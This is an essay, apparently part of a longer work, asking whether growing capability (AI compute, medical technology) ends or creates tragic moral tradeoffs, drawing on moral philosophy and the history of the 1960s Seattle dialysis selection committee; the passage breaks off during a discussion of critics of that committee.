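# Does greater capability remove tragic tradeoffs or create new ones? Evidence from medicine and AI

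## What a tragic tradeoff is, and the hope that capability will end it

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a short post called *Abundant Intelligence*, explaining why the company wanted far more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Altman wrote that ten gigawatts of compute might let AI find a cure for cancer, or might let it tutor every student on earth. (The industry measures data centres by the electric power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) With too little compute, people would have to choose which to put first, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He added that OpenAI aimed to create a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

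Philosophers, legal scholars and psychologists have studied tragic tradeoffs, which are choices in which every available option gives up something that morality seems to require, as when only one of two lives can be saved. Altman's post treats the unwelcome choice it describes as a result of shortage. Capability here means what a person, institution or machine can bring about. If shortage causes tragic tradeoffs in general, they should become rarer as capability grows. The newsletter Metatrends put this hope more strongly in *Solving Everything*, which reads the post as a sketch of "the last era when humanity must choose" between one grand challenge and another.

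The opposite view, that greater capability creates tragic tradeoffs, is older. *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, examines how societies decide who will go without something that everyone needs. Kirkus Reviews opened its review of the book by suggesting that scarcity is relative, and that the better a society becomes at producing new goods through technology, the more scarcity it is likely to face. Nobody has to choose which patients receive a treatment before it is invented, but someone must choose once there are ten machines for a hundred patients.

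The slogan "let's go build" is hard to test. A more testable version is roughly that when people become able to supply much more of a good, fewer of them lose something morality requires because the good is scarce, and no comparable loss results elsewhere. This version assumes that the good is the binding constraint, meaning the single input whose shortage forces the choice, so that more of anything else would not help. It also assumes that claims on the good grow more slowly than the supply.

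Altman's own posts leave room for doubt on both. In *The Gentle Singularity*, also from 2025, he wrote that abundant intelligence and energy would in theory let people have anything else, but he added good governance as a condition, and governance cannot be manufactured. In *Three Observations*, from earlier that year, he reported that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months and that lower prices lead to much more use. Economists call this induced demand, meaning new demand for a good that appears because the good has become available, better or cheaper. *The Gentle Singularity* offers a partial answer, predicting that expectations will rise but capabilities will rise "equally quickly". Taken literally, this means that everyone would be better off, but the gap between what people can do and what they think they owe one another would stay about the same.

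### What makes a tradeoff tragic

TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Dilemma of Moral Overload* describes the basic structure of a moral dilemma for engineering students. The agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds that in a genuine dilemma neither duty overrides the other. Plato's case of the borrowed weapon fails this test. The owner has gone out of his mind and wants the weapon back, but preventing harm plainly outranks returning property, and the borrower can return it later anyway. William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* has a case that is much harder to dismiss. A guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother that one of her two children may live, that she must say which, and that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, so she cannot settle the choice by ranking one duty above another.

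Philosophers dispute whether even Sophie's choice is a strict dilemma. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule out dilemmas, and some later writers hold that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, which she can do. The definition of a tragic tradeoff includes the word "seems" so that it applies whichever side is right. On either view a child dies, and the world would be better if nobody had to make such a choice.

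Martha Nussbaum defends a view close to that last thought in *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000). She separates the "obvious question", what to do, from the "tragic question", whether any of the options is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question but tends to hide the tragic one. She thinks the tragic question is worth asking even when the answer is no, because it makes people consider how to design a society in which such choices arise less often, or not at all. Altman also wants to make such choices rarer, in his case by building.

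We can't count tragic tradeoffs by asking people which decisions they found hard, because difficulty is a poor guide to whether a tradeoff is tragic. Someone choosing between two good jobs may agonise for weeks without wronging anyone. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, the psychologists Hanselmann and Tanner compared routine, taboo and tragic tradeoffs in two experiments and found that how difficult a decision seemed and how bad it felt followed different patterns. Moral values can even make a decision easier, since people often refuse to weigh them against anything else.

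A choice can also seem tragic only because the person making it lacks information. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who was torn between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. Some readers say he just didn't know enough, and that he should have fought if he would make a difference to the war and stayed with his mother if he wouldn't. Others say the two duties were equally strong and no forecast would have helped him. Better prediction by AI could resolve conflicts that come from ignorance, but not conflicts between equally strong duties.

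*Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, by the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky (2022), compares two cases in which patients need the same scarce treatment. In the first, the treatment would give one patient a ninety per cent chance of survival and another fifty, so a hospital that wants to save the most lives treats the patient with the better chance. In the second, the chances are equal but one patient has many more years to live. A hospital that wants to save the most years of life treats that patient, but the goal of saving the most lives doesn't favor either one. Even with a perfect prognosis for each patient, the hospital would still have to decide whether to count lives or years of life.

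A taboo tradeoff, by contrast, sets something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) presents a tragic and a taboo version of the same story. In both, a hospital director named Robert decides whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the tragic version, a second boy who is equally sick needs the same liver. In the taboo version, there is no second boy, but the transplant will cost a million dollars that the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors.

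The two stories are more alike than they look, since better equipment and better doctors presumably save someone too, though nobody knows who. Institutions can use this similarity. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people outraged by a taboo tradeoff often go along with it once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. An official's description of a choice is therefore weak evidence of what kind of choice it is.

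Even the cause of a shortage can depend on how it is described. In *Rationing Expensive Lifesaving Medical Treatments* (1985), the law professor Maxwell Mehlman distinguishes technical scarcity, where nobody can currently produce more of a treatment, from scarcity caused by cost, where more would be available if somebody paid. He points out that a large enough reward might bring in many more donor organs, so their shortage, which looks clearly technical, can also look like the result of a decision about money and about whether organs should be for sale.

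### What remains after the best choice

Moral residue is the duty or regret that remains after someone has taken the best available option. In W. D. Ross's example, a person rightly breaks a trivial promise to help someone in need, but still ought to make it up to whoever they let down.

Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Ruth Marcus, have used moral residue, the guilt that remains after a choice, to argue that genuine dilemmas exist. On this argument, Sartre's student would rightly feel guilt whichever way he went, and since guilt is appropriate only where someone has done wrong, he would have done wrong either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this argument is circular, because regret would fit the case as well as guilt does. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic, to save the soldier's life, will regret the pain intensely but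 has done nothing wrong. This reply seems right. Distress among doctors or officials is therefore a reason to look closely at the choice they faced, but it doesn't prove that every option was wrong.

The medic's case also shows that greater capability can leave less to regret about a choice without removing the choice. With a full supply of anaesthetic, the soldier would still have lost his leg, but most of what there was to regret would be gone.

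### How much to provide, and who gets it

Calabresi and Bobbitt distinguish two choices about a scarce good. The first-order choice is how much of it to provide, and the second-order choice is who gets it. Bobbitt returned to the distinction in an essay for Time during the COVID-19 pandemic. With ventilators, the first-order choice is how many a country makes, and the second-order choice is which patient gets the last free one.

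Second-order choices are miserable because every rule for making them gives something up. Bobbitt goes through the candidates. Serving people in order of arrival penalises those without a doctor or insurance. A lottery throws away what doctors know about each patient's condition. "The greatest good for the greatest number" leaves the good undefined: it might mean lives, or years of life, or the survival of enough nurses to treat everyone else. He and Calabresi found that societies tend not to settle on a rule but to move from one to another, shoring up whichever value they have lately neglected. (Bobbitt uses "tragic" more broadly than Tetlock does. For him any choice that forces a society to put a price on life counts, so his tragic choices include many that Tetlock would call taboo.)

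In these terms, Altman offers a first-order answer to a second-order question when he says that nobody need decide which use of compute comes first if there is enough for both. That can work, but building more compute takes money, electricity and engineers that people could have used for other things. Mehlman makes the corresponding point about medicine, that raising the supply of a treatment to avoid rationing it means restricting the supply of something else. Instead of choosing whether to use compute for cancer or tutoring, people may have to choose whether to build compute or, say, clinics.

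Altman's example is also not obviously tragic. The same data centre could be used first to cure cancer and then to run the tutors, so choosing one project only delays the other. Someone who dies of cancer during a delay loses far more than a student who waits a year for a better tutor. Many people would say that the cure comes first, in which case one claim overrides the other, as in Plato's case.

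Some conflicts don't come from a shortage. A criminal defence lawyer owes her client confidentiality and owes the court candour, and she cannot honour both if the client lies under oath. Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them. The lawyer's rules are consistent in this sense, since there is a possible world in which clients don't commit perjury. In these terms, the hope about capability is that technology can bring the actual world closer to one where the rules don't conflict. That is easy to picture for hospital beds, but it is hard to see how more computing power would help the lawyer.

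### Three things a new capability can do to a choice

1. The choice disappears. Everyone with a claim on the good gets it, and nobody needs a rule for turning people away.
2. The choice becomes rarer or less costly. Fewer people face it, or those who lose out lose less: a month's wait, for instance, where it used to be a life.
3. The choice moves. People now face a conflict at another point in the system, or different people face it, or it sets different values against each other.

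We would have good evidence that a tragic choice had disappeared if people with the same need as those once turned away now received the good, if this lasted after demand had time to respond, and if nobody with an equally strong claim lost out as a result. A closed committee or an empty waiting list is not enough, because officials can empty a list by tightening the rules for joining it.

To judge whether a tragic choice has become rarer, we need the rate at which people who could have benefited from a good are refused it or die for lack of it. Raw counts mislead in both directions, because a new treatment enlarges the group with a claim on it. To judge whether the choice has become less harmful, we need to know how much each person who goes without loses.

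It is hardest to show that a tradeoff has moved, since a new conflict may have nothing to do with the new capability. The evidence has to connect them, either through a traceable mechanism or through a comparison with places that did not get the capability. A move to another point is the easiest to see. Perry and Zarsky note that the bottleneck in health care shifted during the pandemic, and that at some stages hospitals ran short of oxygen. A choice moves to another person when, for example, a family takes over a decision from an official. It moves to another value when a technical shortage ends and cost becomes the limit, so that a choice between two lives becomes a choice between saving a life and staying within a budget.

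None of this means that moving a tragic tradeoff is a failure. Before a treatment exists, everyone with the disease dies and nobody chooses. Afterwards some live, but somebody now has a painful duty that nobody had before, because people can owe a rescue only if they are able to perform it. An assessment of the treatment should include the number of lives saved as well as the number of conflicts and the harm each one causes, because counting only tragic choices would make the treatment look like a step backwards.

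### Why medicine is a good test

Medicine is a useful source of evidence because lives are at stake, records go back decades, and the people choosing have often had to write down their rules, as in the triage protocols that American states prepared for the pandemic and the work of the Seattle committee that selected patients for dialysis in the 1960s. But the record is incomplete, and Bobbitt mentions hospitals that withdrew their protocols after the public saw them. Medical examples also tend to overrepresent scarcity. Kirkus Reviews observed that Calabresi and Bobbitt drew most of their examples from medical technology, where many innovations cannot easily reach everyone. To balance this, the evidence should include shortages that ended completely, in medicine or elsewhere.

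Theory can establish which outcomes are possible but not how common they are. Case histories show the mechanism but favour memorable cases. Researchers can better separate cause from coincidence where capacity changed for reasons unrelated to patients' needs. Experiments and surveys measure how people and AI models judge a choice, not whether the choice was tragic. AI systems now in use can be observed directly, but only over a few years at most. For advanced AI, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most kinds of work, there may be nothing yet to observe, so claims about it have to rest on argument and on how closely its shortages would resemble those people have already lived through.

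## Theory: when new options remove a moral conflict and when they add one

The hope that plenty will end hard choices is older than AI. In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume imagined a world in which nature gave everyone whatever they could want, without any work. He thought nobody there would have invented property or rules for sharing things. "Why call this object mine", he asked, if anyone who loses it need only reach out for another just as good? His real-world examples were air and water. People need both more than almost anything else, yet generally left them in common, and nobody wronged a neighbour by using them freely.

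At the opposite extreme, Hume thought the strict rules of justice also lapse for people who have just survived a shipwreck or are starving in a besieged city, who will take whatever keeps them alive. Rules for sharing are therefore useful only between the two extremes, when there is something to divide but too little of it. A society that starts out poor and gets steadily richer passes through that middle stage. Medical treatments can follow a similar course, from not existing to being scarce and then, sometimes, to being plentiful, though the parallel is loose because Hume was thinking of people driven to save themselves. On this reading, Altman and the Kirkus reviewer could both be right about different stages of the same growth.

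Growth can also make a plentiful good scarce. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives fresh air and clean water as examples of goods that raised no question of fair distribution before the industrial revolution. They raise such questions now because industry made other goods abundant partly by using up air and water that had been free.

The twentieth-century philosopher John Rawls named two conditions under which a society needs principles of justice. One is moderate scarcity, his term for Hume's middle state, and the other is disagreement about what makes a life good. As Tebble explains in *On the Circumstances of Justice* (2016), Rawls allowed that people might largely overcome scarcity but expected deep religious and philosophical differences to remain.

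### Arranging the world so that duties fit together

Hume described a world without conflicts over goods, but he gave nobody a duty to bring it about. Ruth Marcus proposed a duty to prevent moral conflicts in a 1980 paper on moral dilemmas. Greenspan (1983), discussing that paper, describes a doctor who ought to save each of two patients who need him equally, but who cannot save both. For Marcus the dilemma is real, meaning that it wouldn't go away if the doctor knew more. She concluded that people have a further duty to act so that whenever they ought to do two things, they can do both. In the simplest case, this means never making two promises if keeping one would mean breaking the other. Marcus meant this duty as an aim, so it holds even for people who can't fully achieve it.

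Nussbaum asks something similar of a whole society, and applies it to the basic entitlements that a constitution might guarantee. Her later book *Creating Capabilities* (2011) describes poor parents in India who needed their children's wages and also owed them an education. The state of Kerala removed this conflict without new technology, by introducing flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages.

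In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012) argue that technology can help resolve moral conflicts. They build on the economist Timur Kuran's idea of moral overload. A person has several values, each with a minimum level she must reach, and a set of options restricted by physical and practical limits. She is morally overloaded when no option reaches every minimum. Most of Kuran's remedies require her to change her behavior, beliefs or values. She can do extra good later to compensate, avoid situations where her values conflict, rationalize her choice (for example, by persuading herself that the train is more comfortable than the car), or revise her values. Van den Hoven and colleagues add innovation, which gives her more options without changing her values.

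One of their examples is a parent whose new neighbours have invited him to a housewarming party. He feels obliged to go, but he also has to look after his baby and has no babysitter. A baby monitor lets him do both, which would have been impossible in ancient Greece.

They put Marcus's principle into deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Write OA for "A is obligatory" and MA for "A is possible". For two duties the principle is

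O((OA & OB) → M(A & B)).

In words, it ought to be the case that if A and B are both obligatory, doing both is possible. "Possible" here means feasible with the available tools, so it depends on technology. In the parent's case, doing both is impossible with an older technology, S, but possible with a newer one, T. If it is possible only with T, it follows that O((OA & OB) → T), or roughly that anyone with both duties ought to have T. Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that people in this position should look for such a technology, and they suggest that moral residue often drives technical progress.

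But an "if … then" statement is also true when its first half is false. The parent would satisfy the principle equally well if he no longer had a duty to go to the party, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer inventing the monitor to dropping the duty. Van den Hoven and colleagues are wary of dropping duties, and they quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always weakens it. Their case for technology therefore depends on the duties staying as they were, and so does the argument that capability removes conflicts.

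### A model of options and duties

Suppose each of a person's duties permits some of her available options and rules out others. Her duties conflict when no available option satisfies all of them.

Adding new options while nothing else changes can end a conflict but can never start one. Let X be the set of available options and P the set of options that satisfy every duty. A conflict exists when X and P have no member in common. If X grows and P stays the same, any option they already shared is still in both.

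The proof assumes that all the old options remain available, that nobody acquires new duties, and that whether an option fulfils a duty does not depend on what other options are available. The third assumption is easy to overlook, and it fails for a duty to save as many patients as possible, because treating one patient fulfils that duty when there is one machine but violates it when there are two. Whenever a new technology seems to have created a moral conflict, at least one of these assumptions must have failed.

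In a simple example, Ann, Ben and Cara are dying, and each machine can keep one patient alive. At first the machines work only for the disease Ann and Ben have. Later, doctors learn to use them for Cara's.

| Machines | Patients who could benefit | Live | Die | Must someone choose between patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 3 | No |
| 1 | Ann, Ben | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Ann, Ben | 2 | 1 | No |
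| 2 | Ann, Ben, Cara | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Ann, Ben, Cara | 3 | 0 | No |

Capability grows at every step and the number of survivors never falls, but the tragic choice appears, disappears, comes back and disappears again. Someone who looked only at the second and third rows would conclude that technology ends tragic choices, and someone who looked only at the third and fourth would conclude that it creates them. The step from the third row to the fourth saves no additional patients. Two still live and one still dies, but now somebody has to decide which one dies.

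### Duties that grow with ability

Whether treating Cara's disease *created* a conflict depends on when the duty to treat her began. Most moral philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. On this principle, nobody owed Cara treatment while no treatment would work, so the discovery added a duty.

The alternative is that the duty already existed and nobody could fulfil it. Van den Hoven and colleagues allow for this, since their formula covers obligations that people cannot yet meet. Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, gives the example of Jaap, who believes he is obliged to attend a protest in the United States but can't afford the flight. He feels that he has left a duty undone. If that feeling is accurate, all three patients in the first row of the table had unmet claims, and in every later row the number of unmet claims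 either falls or stays the same.

On both views, the same patients died, but the views differ over whether earlier doctors were failing anyone. "Ought implies can" fits ordinary judgement better on this point, since people don't blame medieval physicians for never transplanting a kidney.

"Ought implies can" doesn't turn an ability into a duty, though. It excuses people who can't help and leaves open what everyone else owes. A new ability creates a new duty only when combined with an existing one, such as a duty to rescue anyone we can without unreasonable burden. Doctors plausibly have such a duty. The parent with the baby monitor has no duty that strong, but he has lost an excuse, and if he would rather stay at home, he now has to say so.

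Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, treat this loss of excuses as a general effect of technology that adds options. They also give an example of a conflict removed, in which a person has two friends holding a birthday party and a retirement party on the same day. Before cars and good public transport, he might have had to pick one. Now he can spend some time at each, and he may even promise both friends that he will come. But technology can also create new demands. When people had telephones only at home, they could still be out of reach when they went out. Mobile phones ended that, so anyone who doesn't answer now has to explain why. De Proost and Segers, in *Revisiting the ought implies can dictum in light of disruptive medical innovation* (2023), think that consumer genetic tests, big data analytics and wearable devices may give reasons to rethink "ought implies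 can". Someone who wears a heart monitor, for instance, can't easily claim that he had no way of knowing.

Danaher and Sætra say they are describing changes in what people believe and do, and that the moral truth may not change. This limits what their examples can show. Not answering a phone call disappoints an expectation, but that is far from wronging someone. In Cara's case the gap between expectation and duty is much narrower, because she dies if nobody treats her. They also mention that a new option, mechanical ventilation, led people to revise a basic concept by prompting the definition of brain death.

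### New claimants

A conflict can also return because more people need the good than before. In 1971 the American physician and essayist Lewis Thomas gave a reason to expect this in medicine. He used the term "halfway technology" for treatments, such as organ transplants and artificial organs, that make up for the effects of a disease or postpone death without curing or preventing the disease. He thought that treatments based on a real understanding of the disease, such as antibiotics, were usually simpler and cheaper.

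A hospital needs far more machines if they keep patients alive than if they cure them. In the long run, the number of patients in treatment at any time is the number who start each year multiplied by the years each one stays. Suppose two people fall ill each year. If a month on a machine cures them, one machine will nearly always be enough. If the machine keeps them alive for ten years without curing them, the hospital needs twenty. If doctors then improve the treatment so that patients live for fifteen years, it needs thirty, and a hospital with only twenty would have to start turning people away because the treatment got better. Prevention, such as the polio vaccine, has the opposite effect because it stops people from needing the machine at all.

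A halfway treatment doesn't always lead to shortage. Thyroid hormone tablets keep people well for decades without curing them, and they are cheap enough to make that doctors in rich countries don't have to choose who gets them. A halfway treatment leads to tragic choices when it also ties up something scarce for every year the patient lives. Shortage therefore depends on how fast claims accumulate compared with how fast supply can grow, and Thomas's distinction is a useful clue to that.

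Induced demand adds claimants by another route. Imagine that ten people need a machine and the hospital has none. If nobody else comes forward, ten machines end the shortage. But suppose that each machine the hospital installs draws in r further claimants on average. With m machines, the shortage is

10 + rm − m = 10 − (1 − r)m.

If r is one half, the hospital needs to buy twenty machines rather than ten to end the shortage. If r is one, the shortage stays at ten however many machines it buys, and if r is more than one, buying machines makes the shortage worse. With a treatment for a disease, the shortage can't keep growing this way, because only so many people have the disease. Continued growth is easier to imagine for compute, because people keep thinking of new uses for it.

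Who the extra claimants are matters as much as how many there are. Doctors may never refer a patient if they know she has no chance of getting a machine. When the hospital gets more machines, she appears on the list for the first time, although she was already dying. Other newcomers may have milder illness and would do nearly as well without the machine. Both kinds of patient make the list longer, but refusing a machine to someone with mild illness is much less tragic.

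### Options that close other options, and goods that are relative

Suppose the hospital pays for the second machine by closing a clinic that would have saved another patient, Dan. Before the purchase, it could save Dan and either Ann or Ben. Afterwards, it saves Ann and Ben, and Dan dies. This creates no new conflict for the hospital, which had duties to all three patients and could only save two of them. The new machine just gave it another way to fail one of them. But Dan has lost an option, and he may have had no say in it.

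Danaher and Sætra make the same distinction. They write that giving some people new options can take options away from others, but that in most cases technology increases the options of society as a whole. The model's result therefore holds for a society that can still do everything it could do before, but not for every member of it.

Options can also disappear when outside conditions change. Engineers designed the Eastern Scheldt barrier in the Netherlands to reconcile two duties: protecting the land from storm surges and preserving the tides that the estuary's wildlife needs. Rising seas are bringing the conflict back, though the technology and the duties haven't changed, because the barrier has to close more often and each closure protects the land but disrupts the estuary. Buysschaert (2025) studied what people would tolerate as climate change makes closures more frequent.

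Positional goods cause a different kind of problem. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose value depends on having more of them than others do. He compared competition for them to a crowd in which everybody stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. If a hundred students compete for ten university places, excellent tutoring for all of them will teach them a great deal, but ninety will still be turned away. Parents who owed their child a fair chance might once have met that duty with an hour of tutoring a week. If every other child now gets five hours, one hour is still the same option in the model, but it no longer satisfies the duty.

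Hirsch's argument applies only weakly where lives are at stake, because Ann's survival is worth no less to her if Ben also survives. Morality also does not usually require that a person get into a top university. Positional goods therefore explain little about dialysis or intensive care, though they may explain more about an economy in which AI has made most other things cheap. One exception matters for medicine: what counts as adequate care depends partly on what other patients get, so a hospital may come to violate a duty if its care stays the same while care elsewhere improves.

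### Conflicts that no supply can settle

The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Karl Marx of relying on a technological fix for justice. As Cohen read him, Marx expected communism to produce so much that people would no longer need principles for dividing it. *Analytical Marxism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, quotes the verdict that nobody can still hold Marx's "extravagant, pre-Green, materialist optimism", because of the planet's limits. Some readers of Marx reply that he relied mainly on a change in motives, and that a fairly high level of production would be enough as long as people found fulfilment in working for one another.

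Cohen argued that even if Marx was right that production could create abundance, justice would still be needed, because people can be spiteful and can want to do different things with the same resources. Tebble takes this further with an example of three religious groups. Even with unlimited stone, the groups could not all follow their faiths, because one faith requires a particular temple, another requires a different temple and forbids the first, and the third forbids temples altogether.

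Better motives wouldn't remove moral conflict either. Rawls thought that the ideals of saints can clash as badly as anyone's interests. Tebble borrows a case from the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf in which perfectly unselfish shipwreck survivors each leave all the food for the others, and everyone starves. They still need a rule for sharing the food.

Tebble concludes that scarcity does not help explain why societies need justice. He may be right about whether they need it *at all*, which is his question. But scarcity can still matter for tragic tradeoffs, because a society that ends its shortage of hospital beds will have fewer people dying for lack of one, whatever it does about temples.

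The temple case suggests that we can separate conflicts of scarcity from conflicts of value by asking whether a conflict would remain if there were an unlimited supply of everything anyone could use. Such a supply would end the doctor's conflict between two patients but not the temple conflict.

The number of moral rules in a conflict is not a reliable guide to whether new options will remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conflicts between two rules, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, from conflicts in which one rule creates both duties, as in Sophie's choice. Conflicts under a single rule often come from scarcity, as when a doctor has the same duty to two patients but can treat only one. But Sophie has to choose between her children because a guard is cruel, and more resources would not have helped her. Conflicts between two values, meanwhile, can sometimes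 be resolved through better design.

Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021), in *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, discuss a conflict of this last kind. Early in the pandemic, many people assumed that tracing infections by phone meant giving up privacy. Norway, Lithuania and Germany abandoned apps that collected data centrally, on privacy grounds. Other apps used Bluetooth to alert people who had been near someone infected, without gathering the data in one place, and Europeans adopted these more readily. The choice between health and privacy was therefore partly a choice between two kinds of app. Ishmaev and colleagues also stress that nobody had good evidence of how well the apps worked. The decentralised design showed that health and privacy were compatible in principle, but left open whether any tracing app was worth having. They add that some dilemmas result from earlier decisions,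 such as cuts to health budgets.

New technology can also create a conflict of values when nothing is scarce. Van den Hoven and colleagues give prenatal testing as an example. Once a test can show that a foetus will probably have a certain disease, the parents may have to choose between the value of a life and the avoidance of suffering. More tests wouldn't help them. They can refuse the test, but that is also a decision, and one they didn't face before the test existed. Nuclear power is a milder case. It can cut greenhouse gas emissions, but its waste will be dangerous for thousands of years, so using it creates duties to future generations that making electricity with a watermill, for example, did not.

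### When the conflict that remains is a smaller one

Optimists can accept all of this and still reply that moving to a conflict over something less important is progress. Van den Hoven and colleagues likewise argue that better options reduce the degree of overload even if no option yet meets every duty.

The reply is convincing when the same kind of thing is at stake before and after. If patients used to compete for their lives and now compete for an earlier appointment, nobody has reason to want the old choice back. Even many of the new conflicts may be preferable to one of the old ones. The burden on the person choosing shouldn't change this conclusion much. Hansson described the effects of a dilemma in itself as effects on the chooser's state of mind, and thought that prioritizing them would be an abdication of morality.

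It is harder to apply when the conflict moves to a different value. Van den Hoven and colleagues themselves hold that some values resist tradeoffs, and that no amount of money makes up for the loss of a close friend. If so, there may be no common scale for comparing a conflict over how someone should die with one over who should live. Their standard for moral progress avoids this problem by requiring improvement on every value that matters, but few technologies would meet it. They mention modern farming, which in many Western countries produced more grain per hectare but less per unit of energy.

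A less demanding test is to ask which situation people would choose if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. Nearly everyone would pick two machines over one. The answer is less obvious for the step that made Cara treatable. Someone who didn't know which patient she would be has the same two-in-three chance of surviving before and after that step. But Cara now has a chance if the doctors draw lots, and Ann and Ben are no longer safe. That may well be fairer, but the patients themselves would disagree about whether it is progress.

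### Predictions

Several of these causes can operate at once, but each should leave different traces in the record.

- If a shortage was the only cause of a tragic choice, refusals should stop once supply passes the number of people in need, and they should not come back.
- With a halfway technology, the number of patients in treatment should keep rising for years even if the disease becomes no more common, and better survival should make the shortage worse unless supply keeps up. A cure or a vaccine should free capacity.
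- If duties grow with ability, hospitals should relax their rules about who is eligible *after* capacity expands, and people should start to regard refusals as wrong that they used to accept.
- Induced demand should fill new capacity quickly. If the newcomers benefit as much as earlier patients did, their need was hidden before. If they benefit much less, the demand is new and refusing them costs less.
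- A conflict that has moved should turn up at the next binding constraint, which may be staff, money or donated organs, or among people like Dan whose services shrank to pay for the new ones.
- Extra supply should do nothing to settle conflicts of value, and these may become more common as a treatment reaches more people. A change in the rules, in the design of the technology or in what people believe might reduce them.

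## Case history: dialysis

When a person's kidneys fail, wastes and excess fluid build up in the blood and eventually kill them. In dialysis, a machine draws blood out of the body, passes it along a thin membrane so that wastes seep into a fluid on the other side, and returns the cleaned blood. The Dutch physician Willem Kolff first prolonged a patient's life with an artificial kidney in 1944, after sixteen earlier patients had died (Rettig, 1991, *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*). During the Korean War, doctors used dialysis on soldiers whose kidneys had temporarily stopped working.

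People with irreversible kidney failure needed dialysis every few days for life. Each session meant cutting into an artery and a vein, and patients soon ran out of places to cut. In *Harveian Oration 2025*, a history of kidney medicine, Feehally (2025) puts the condition's death rate in 1950 at 100 per cent.

The main obstacle was access to the bloodstream, and Belding Scribner, a physician at the University of Washington in Seattle, removed it in 1960. Surgeons put one Teflon tube into an artery in the patient's forearm and another into a vein, then joined the two outside the skin with a U-shaped loop, the shunt. Blood kept flowing through the loop between treatments, which prevented clotting. To start a session, a nurse took off the loop and connected the tubes to the machine. Scribner notes in *The Treatment of Chronic Uremia* (1965) that another doctor had tried the same idea with glass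 and rubber in 1944 and failed. Clyde Shields, a machinist, received the first shunt in March 1960 and lived another eleven years.

Once the shunt existed, somebody had to decide for the first time which patients with permanent kidney failure would live, because treatment took ten to twelve hours twice a week and cost about $15,000 a year, more than twice what a typical American family earned. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) reported in Life magazine that Scribner's group stopped taking new patients for thirteen months while they simplified the technique. They also kept the story out of the newspapers, because colleagues who had heard of it were already begging them to take more patients than they could treat.

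### The Seattle committee

The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 in the basement of a nurses' residence. According to Northwest Kidney Centers' *Dr. Christopher Blagg writes about the start of dialysis in Seattle*, the center had three beds and room for nine patients. The county medical society had appointed seven people to choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They worked unpaid and anonymously, and knew the candidates only by number.

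A board of physicians first screened the candidates and removed anyone they thought medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. On the doctors' advice, the committee also ruled out all children and everyone over forty-five. Older patients tended to develop other serious illnesses. The doctors feared that the treatment would terrify children and that the diet might stunt their growth. They also thought it would be wrong to take children if that meant refusing parents, which is a moral judgement, not a medical one. The committee then limited places to residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. That rule eliminated its first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

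Most refusals happened before the committee discussed anybody. University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* gives an estimate by Christopher Blagg, who later ran the centre, that the committee considered about eighty medically suitable people between 1962 and 1967 and accepted sixty. Alexander's figures imply that about 2,000 Americans a year were suitable. Washington had about three million of the country's 186 million people, so its share would have been roughly thirty a year, or 190 over six years. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that more than half of those who could have benefited never reached the committee. Perhaps their own doctors saw no point in referring them.

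The committee members weighed each candidate's age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential". Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories, in which they had to choose two of five candidates. A housewife from Walla Walla would have had to move her family to Seattle, which her husband could not afford. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. They chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker, who had six. Alexander observed that a future candidate would have a better chance if he had many children, no money and few competitors dying of the same disease.

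The members felt very differently about their decisions. The surgeon said that whenever he heard that a rejected patient had died, he felt deep regret and wondered whether they had picked the wrong man. The lawyer said he couldn't honestly claim to be overwrought about the people they turned down. The banker doubted that he had any right to choose, and told himself that they were only picking subjects for an experiment.

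### The criticism and the case for a lottery

Alexander's article made the committee famous, and NBC made a documentary about it. Blagg (1985) recalls in *Chronic renal failure* that some other parts of the country copied the committee, while physicians elsewhere objected. Critics complained that middle-class people were selecting people like themselves. Blagg answered in the University of Washington Magazine article that with so little money and so few machines, somebody had to choose. He was right that the shortage forced the committee to refuse people, but it didn't force them to take churchgoing into account, so his answer doesn't meet the complaint.

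Some of the physicians who objected wanted doctors to decide, perhaps by treating patients in order of arrival. But leaving the decision to doctors would not by itself have kept out social judgements. Feehally reports that Stanley Shaldon, whose programme at a London hospital was the first long-term one outside Seattle, later said the best candidates had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income.

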